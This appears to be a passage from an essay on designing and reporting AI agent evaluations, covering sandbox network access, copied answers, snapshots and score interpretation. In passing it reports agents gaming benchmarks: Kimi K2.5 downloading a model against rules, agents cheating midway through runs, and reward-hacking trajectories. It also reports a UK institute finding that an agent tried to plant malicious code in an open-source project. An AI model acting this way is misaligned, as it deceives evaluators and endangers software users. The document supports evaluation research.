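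An evaluator can check for such changes by retesting the old agent alongside the new one. If the old agent's score has risen too, the web or the sandbox has probably changed. This works only while the old agent is still available, and it takes many runs, because results vary even on the same day. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across three runs. If the evaluator repeated the three runs six months later, the averages could differ by three or four points by chance, so a small effect of changes in the web would be impossible to detect.

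### Remedies and their limits

Rules about which sites an agent can reach don't depend on its honesty. Their main weakness is that answers and ordinary resources are often on the same site. PostTrainBench's agents got legitimate training data, the missing configuration file and copies of the tests from Hugging Face. Designers can block the tests by name, but other datasets may contain the same questions. Cursor's stricter sandbox allows access only to package registries. That may be acceptable for repairing a bug, but it would have prevented both useful lookups in the Opus 4.5 run.

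Site rules also can't stop a model from using fixes it has already memorised. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce some of the original fixes.

A frozen snapshot addresses changes in the web as well as answer retrieval. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev et al., 2026) gives agents 12 research problems to solve offline. Eight come with selected papers and notes, checksums reveal any change to the data, and the answers stay outside the sandbox. An agent tested next year can therefore have the same data and reading material as one tested today.

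But like preinstalled files, a selection like this gives hints and leaves out whatever the designers didn't anticipate. A larger snapshot would reduce both problems but would be harder to check for answers.

Designers also have to choose the snapshot's date. For an old bug, the snapshot has to predate the fix, so it will also lack some later advice about the software. A new task avoids this conflict because no answer to it exists yet. Even then, the snapshot stays the same while newer models train on more recent web pages, so later agents may have information that earlier ones couldn't have had.

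Evaluators who want to keep the network open can at least record what each agent uses. The project on structured recipes stores a digest of every data source, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If the source changes, so does the digest, so anyone repeating the run can tell. A digest can't bring back a deleted dataset, so evaluators also need to keep copies of the files. Even an exact record of one run doesn't show what another agent would have found on the same day.

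Unpublished tasks, such as those in TasteVal, are probably the best way to combine realistic access with a meaningful score. But they are expensive to write and keep secret, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are fair. They may not stay secret, because an agent can reveal parts of a task in its searches. Keeping a task secret also doesn't remove flaws like those in BaitBench or stop the rest of the web from changing.

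Reviewing trajectories can catch cheating that the other measures miss, but the review has to cover the whole run. *BenchShield* (2026) found that agents often cheat partway through, after a good deal of legitimate work, so checking the starting files or the final answer isn't enough. PostTrainBench's judge reads the code that an agent leaves behind, so it may miss something the agent did earlier. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can overlook cheating and can also flag legitimate work.

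Full trajectories are hard to review because they are long. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes 169 trajectories that contain reward hacking, most of it inserted by the researchers. The median trajectory has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. A reviewer may also be unable to tell whether an agent opened a project's website to read the documentation or to find the fix until seeing what the agent does next.

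Evaluators who detect a copied answer still don't know how the agent would have done without it. They can give the run a low score, which may understate the agent's skill, or exclude the task, as in *Ouroboros*. The remaining tasks may then be unrepresentative, for example because they come from obscure projects whose fixes are harder to find. Running the task again with the answer blocked is more informative but takes more time and compute.

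### When reuse is part of the job

One objection to these restrictions is that engineers also copy published solutions, such as fixes from issue trackers. An engineer who spends two days fixing a bug that a library's maintainers have already fixed is wasting the employer's money, so an agent that finds the published fix in a minute is doing the job well.

PostTrainBench, which is meant to measure whether an agent can train a model, is an even clearer example. The official post-trained models scored more than twice as high as the best agent's models, so a company that needed a small assistant would usually want its engineer to download an official one. Kimi K2.5 did this, which broke the rules because a downloaded model doesn't show whether the agent can train one.

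Training on the test questions is different, because it would also be a mistake at work. The engineer in the leaf project wants a model that identifies diseases in new photographs. A model that has memorised the test photographs gets an excellent score but may be useless in a field.

Whether a test should allow reuse therefore depends on what its score is meant to predict. If similar solutions would be available in the real work, finding and adapting them is part of the skill, and the sandbox should allow it. If the real problems will be new, a score earned with a published answer doesn't show whether the agent can solve them, even if using the answer was sensible.

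Real work usually includes some bugs with published fixes and some without. Suppose an agent can repair 70% of bugs by itself and 95% when a published fix exists. If one in ten of a company's bugs has a published fix, the agent will repair about 72.5% overall. With open access, it would score 95% on a test made up entirely of old public bugs. That score would exaggerate the agent's value to this company, even though looking up fixes is legitimate there. For a company that mostly maintains public software, the same score could be much closer to the truth.

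Jain likewise accepts that broad access may be part of the task in some tests, and advises evaluators to decide what to measure and to describe the sandbox when they report results. Reporting separate success rates for tasks with and without a published answer would also help. A company could then weight the two rates by how often its own problems already have a public solution.

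## How to match a sandbox to the work it is meant to represent

Whether a test should let agents copy published solutions depends on what its score is meant to predict. The same goes for letting them use documentation, packages, models and advice from colleagues. Test designers have made good arguments for closed, filtered and open sandboxes, but those arguments support different uses of the score.

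### The arguments for each setting

The main argument for a closed sandbox is that other people can repeat the test. Avanesyan and colleagues, whose 12 science problems run offline, also make the reference scores for agents repeatable. For each problem they provide code that anyone can run for two solutions, one that uses no knowledge of the field and one that reproduces a published method. On a problem about detecting new physics in particle collisions, these solutions score 0.327 and 0.912, so an agent that scores 0.8 has covered about four-fifths of the distance between them. On seven of the 12 problems, at least one of the eight models tested had a higher average score than the reproduced method. Evaluators can rerun both solutions in two years to check that nothing has changed, which they can't do with a group of engineers who took the test once.

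A closed sandbox can still give agents plenty to read. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) calls its design "open book, fixed toolbox". In its 26 long engineering tasks, six of them in ML, agents can search and read web pages as they stood on 1 October 2026, but can't download packages, code, data or models. The snapshot predates the tasks' release, so agents that searched for solutions found none. However, four of 600 trial search sessions returned later or undatable content, and the search tool slightly favoured papers and packages that became prominent only after the cutoff.

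People who favour filtered sandboxes want agents to have ordinary working resources without the answers. Koch and colleagues modelled their biology tasks on delegation, in which a scientist chooses the question and the general methods and leaves the analysis to the agent. A scientist who delegates this way expects the agent to install software. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 500 coding tasks from real GitHub projects. Its search tool covers the web, but a blocklist removes each project's own pages and stops commands that would fetch its code. An agent can therefore read about a related library but not copy the original fix.

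A pilot run can show whether a sandbox needs a filter rather than full isolation. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tested agents on logic problems known as SAT, at first with internet access and later with restrictions. The researchers thought full isolation would be "bulletproof", but they wanted agents to be able to install packages, so they turned off the search tool and told agents not to use the internet. No agent tried to install anything, so full isolation would have given better protection without hindering the agents.

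The argument for an open sandbox is that designers can't foresee everything a task will need. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access, and let them install whatever else they needed. In one chemistry task, a model given only the names of compounds installed a program that converts such names into molecular structures. Strong models used outside resources in 6.2% of their turns on average, and in 18.4% in chemistry. This design also saved storage, because one 1.1-gigabyte installation served every task, while ready-made sandboxes for thousands of coding tasks can take up to 6 terabytes. But Cheng and colleagues compared models that had a sandbox with models that had none, so their results don't show how much internet access contributed.

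Evaluators also choose open internet access when they want to know the most an agent could do. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents unrestricted access and disabled their cyber safeguards for this reason, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. In the most serious of the 19 incidents, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute said none of the attempts caused real-world harm. ML tasks require much more reading and downloading than posting, so designers can avoid much of this risk with a proxy that lets agents fetch files but not send them.

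### What the score should show

These arguments conflict much less once evaluators say what they want to learn. In the leaf project, for example, three people might test the same agent for different reasons.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well an agent can train an image model without looking anything up. A closed sandbox suits this test, because with web access a high score might be due to a good tutorial. The sandbox must still contain the usual libraries and a few pretrained models, since the test is meant to exclude only outside advice and nobody does this work without libraries.

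Suppose a company that sells plant-disease software wants to know whether the agent could take over an engineer's work. The sandbox should have the company's own network rules, code repository and old training settings, and someone to answer questions. Open access to the public web alone would leave out these private sources and might include sites that the company's firewall blocks.

A safety team wants to know the most the agent could achieve, so it should give the agent open access, current software, plenty of time and several attempts. Any restriction might hide an ability. A low score caused by a missing package is a serious error here, because it could make a capable agent look harmless. The team should also use unpublished tasks, so that the agent has no answers to copy.

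NIST, the US standards agency, says that an evaluation's tasks and scoring have to capture what the evaluator intended. If the company used the researcher's closed test, for example, it would probably underestimate the agent.

### What agents remember and what they lack

Studies of people's lookups are a poor guide to what an agent needs, because an agent remembers much of the public text that people look up. Cole and colleagues told agents that a search tool was available, but the agents used it in only 13% of runs, even though the tasks had time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The students in Brandt and colleagues' study went online an average of 18 times in two and a half hours.

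When agents did search, they seldom found a method they couldn't have thought of themselves. Cole and colleagues reviewed 363 runs in which agents used the web and found 180 retrieved ideas that were used in the final work. In 132 cases (73%), the same model had also come up with the idea in runs without web access. The models may also have been able to think of the other 48, since an idea can be missing from a few offline runs by chance.

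Agents mostly looked up details. One agent had already planned how to speed up a calculation on an Nvidia B300 graphics card but needed the exact syntax of an instruction. Nine minutes after finding the syntax, it had a faster program that worked. Others retrieved missing function definitions for a database library and had working code within minutes. People do similar searches to remind themselves of details they have forgotten, but the agents were probably looking up facts that were rare or new in their training data.

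When an agent doesn't search, it may already have the right answer, or it may be relying on outdated information, like the old `map` line for Spark. There is some evidence that agents search too little. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its usual instructions and with instructions that encouraged searching. The new instructions increased web searches to about 2.8 times the original number and raised the average score from 48.5 to 56.7. The experiment changed the agent's instructions, not its web access, and the new instructions may also have helped in ways other than increasing searches.

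More searching can introduce errors. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent looked up a version of the web framework Django that was newer than the one the project used, and then wrote code that was incompatible with the project's older tests. Web pages newer than the installed packages are therefore useful only if the agent checks which versions are installed.

An agent's memory can't replace files or what only colleagues know. Designers who rely on studies of human lookups will therefore probably give agents more text than they need, but too few files and too few people to ask.

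### Estimating how much of the need a setting covers

A simple formula helps to compare settings. If people or agents have several kinds of need, the coverage of a setting s is:

C(s) = Σₖ wₖ × aₖ(s)

Here wₖ is the share of all needs that are of kind k, and aₖ(s) is how far the setting meets them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The weights add up to 1, so coverage also runs from 0 to 1.

The interviews by Coban and colleagues can supply rough weights. The 18 developers named eight kinds of knowledge they would look for, with 66 mentions in total.

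| What developers looked for | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, foundations and terminology | 27 | 41% |
| Solution patterns, step-by-step instructions and code | 29 | 44% |
| Libraries and pretrained models | 10 | 15% |

A sandbox that allows downloads from a package registry and a model hub but has no web pages fully meets the needs in the last row and none of the others, so its coverage for a person is 10/66, or 15%. If an agent remembers everything in the first row, those 27 needs are met in every setting, and coverage for the agent in the same sandbox rises to 37/66, or 56%.

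| What the sandbox provides | Coverage for a person | Coverage for an agent that remembers the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Neither web pages nor downloads | 0% | 41% |
| Package and model downloads only | 15% | 56% |
| Web pages only | 85% | 85% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The more an agent remembers, the larger the share of its remaining needs that are for files. If we leave out what the agent already knows, 39 needs remain, and libraries and pretrained models make up 26% of them instead of 15%. If the agent also remembers solution patterns and instructions, only 22 needs remain, and the share rises to 45%.

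The values of aₖ(s) can also lie between 0 and 1. A web page can supply a short piece of code but not always a whole repository. If web pages meet only half of the 12 needs for code, the coverage of a sandbox that has only web pages falls from 85% to 76%.

These percentages show how the calculation works but are not good estimates, because they are based on how many developers mentioned each need, not how often they had it. A developer who installs libraries every day counts the same as one who does it once a year. If developers needed libraries five times as often as the count suggests, and everything else stayed the same, libraries and pretrained models would make up 38% of needs instead of 15%. The list also has no entry for datasets or facts that only colleagues know.

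The formula has another weakness, which better data wouldn't fix. It treats needs as interchangeable, so plenty of documentation can make up for a missing model in the coverage score. In the leaf project, a sandbox with 85% coverage but no pretrained model would be nearly useless. Designers should first make sure that a sandbox has everything essential to the task, and use coverage only to compare sandboxes that meet this requirement.

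### Tests of the same tasks with and without access

Measuring the effect of access is better than estimating it from the needs of the work. Cole and colleagues ran five models on all 26 of their tasks, eight times with the search tool and eight times without. Offering search made almost no difference on average, raising the score by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval from -0.011 to 0.018).

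That doesn't show that search is useless, since agents rarely used it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a task can't measure the effect of a tool if the agent finishes without using it. If search affected only the 13% of runs that used it, an average gain of 0.003 would mean a gain of about 0.02 in those runs, and the upper end of the interval would mean a gain of about 0.14. Evaluators could drop tasks on which agents don't use the tool, but they should decide to do so before seeing the results, or they may keep the tasks that show the effect they hoped for.

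Cole and colleagues dealt with the problem by telling two of the models to research earlier work before writing any code. On five tasks, agents searched in 79 of 80 runs, but on average they scored the same as agents with similar instructions and no web access. The interval for the difference ran from -0.035 to 0.035, so a small benefit or harm is possible.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of this result. Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if adapting public work would still leave a lot of engineering to do, and they rejected tasks that leading agents already did well. A web page is therefore unlikely to contain most of a solution. Much ordinary ML work, such as adapting a standard image model to images of leaves, is closer to what tutorials describe.

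Chen and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on coding tasks, some of which they chose because the necessary information was outside the project. Seven of eight models did better with filtered web search, and the average gain was 1.6 points out of 100. If each model had been equally likely to improve or get worse, seven or more would have improved only about 3.5% of the time. But of 32 comparisons of one model's scores on one type of task with and without search, 20 showed an improvement and ten a decline.

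Search helped most with repairs that required knowledge of a scientific field, adding an average of 3.4 points. It added only 1.3 points when agents had to adapt a project to a new version of a library, although this is the kind of change that makes people search. One likely reason is that the new version was already installed, so agents could read its code and run the project's tests.

An older result shows a much larger effect when somebody supplies the right text. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises SciCode, a test in which models write scientific programs. With background written by scientists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about eight of the 65 complete problems (12.3%), up from about three (4.6%) without it. The model didn't have to find this background or decide whether to trust it. The model also dates from 2024, and current models probably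 remember much more of the background.

| Experiment | Tasks | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | 26 engineering tasks, including ML | Search offered | +0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Cole and colleagues | Five of the same tasks | Search offered, with instructions to do research | 0.000 on the same scale |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 coding tasks | Filtered search offered | +1.6 points out of 100 |
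| SciCode, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues | 65 scientific coding problems | Relevant background supplied | 4.6% to 12.3% solved |

The type of web access may matter even less than whether there is any. *EverydayBench* (2026) had an agent do 25 everyday digital tasks, once with only a search tool and once with full control of a browser. The agent passed 32.0% of them both times. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and none of the tasks were ML work.

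These experiments all varied access to text, and none compared agents that could download packages, models and datasets with agents that couldn't. Those are the resources that agents are least able to replace from memory. The small effects of web search are a good reason not to worry much about blocking it in a test of difficult engineering, but they don't justify blocking downloads.

### Separating legitimate gains from copied answers

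In an invented example, an evaluator gives an agent the same 40 ML tasks in each of three settings. Reviewers then read the records and find that the agent copied a published answer in five of its successful runs in the open sandbox.

| Setting | Successes out of 40 | Success rate | Rate if copied answers count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 12 | 30% | 30% |
| Filtered | 20 | 50% | 50% |
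| Open | 26 | 65% | 52.5% |

The success rate appears to be 35 percentage points higher with open access than in the closed sandbox. If the five copied answers count as failures, the gain falls to 22.5 points, because copying accounts for the other 12.5. The open sandbox then has only one more success than the filtered one, so the filter blocked most of the copying while keeping nearly all of the benefit of legitimate access.

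The evaluator shouldn't conclude much from that one success, because 40 runs are too few for precise estimates. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval around the 22.5-point gain extends about 21 points in each direction, so access might have helped a great deal or hardly at all. Using the same tasks in each setting and running each task several times can each narrow the interval.

Counting every copied answer as a failure may be too strict, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. It succeeded in 21 of the other 35 open runs, or 60%. At that rate, it would have solved three of the five tasks without copying. Legitimate access would then account for 30 points and copying for five. But agents may copy mainly when a task is hard for them, in which case the strict count is closer to the truth. Repeating the five tasks with the published answers blocked would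 be the best test.

The count can also be too strict if the real job allows copying. AISI, the UK institute mentioned above, defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules. If the company in the leaf project lets its engineers use published fixes, the 65% may be the right figure for it, as long as such fixes exist for its own problems about as often as for those in the test.

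However, reviewers may have missed some copying, including in the filtered sandbox, so evaluators should publish both rates and explain how they looked for copied answers. NIST recommends AI tools for this, because spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

### Choosing a setting and reporting it

Evaluators also need to check that a restriction worked. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) disabled web search in Codex, but agents could still reach the web through another tool. Agents tried to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs. The researchers were able to exclude all five blocks of runs in which this happened only because they had kept the logs.

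Scores also depend on conditions unrelated to the network. Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher out of 100 on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four. The number of attempts also matters. Zhang and colleagues note that one 2024 model won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts at MLE-bench's competitions, but won at least one medal in eight attempts 34.1% of the time. Comparing an agent's best of several attempts with a person's single attempt therefore favours the agent.

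The table matches each purpose with a setting. In every case, the report should also give the time limit, the number of attempts and the agent's instructions about network access.

| What the score should show | Setting | Conditions for the human comparison | What else to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent can do without looking anything up | Closed, with the necessary packages, data and several pretrained models | The same files and time, with no web or AI assistant, or a published method that anyone can rerun | Package versions, the agent's training cutoff, whether the network block held |
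| Progress from one agent to the next | Closed, with frozen snapshots of web pages and packages | The same snapshots and search tool | Snapshot dates, limits on searches, share of runs that used search |
| How an agent would do in a particular job | The employer's own network rules, with its code, past projects and somebody to answer questions | Engineers with their usual resources, including current AI assistants | Blocked requests, questions asked, cost, success rates with and without a published answer |
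| The most an agent could do | Open for reading and downloading, with unpublished tasks and plenty of time | Experts with the web, AI assistants and as many attempts as the agent | How evaluators chose the best attempt, cost, how reviewers looked for copying |
| How much one resource helps | Two settings that differ only in that resource | People in both settings, if the claim covers people too | How often agents used the resource, the confidence interval, results with copied answers counted both ways |
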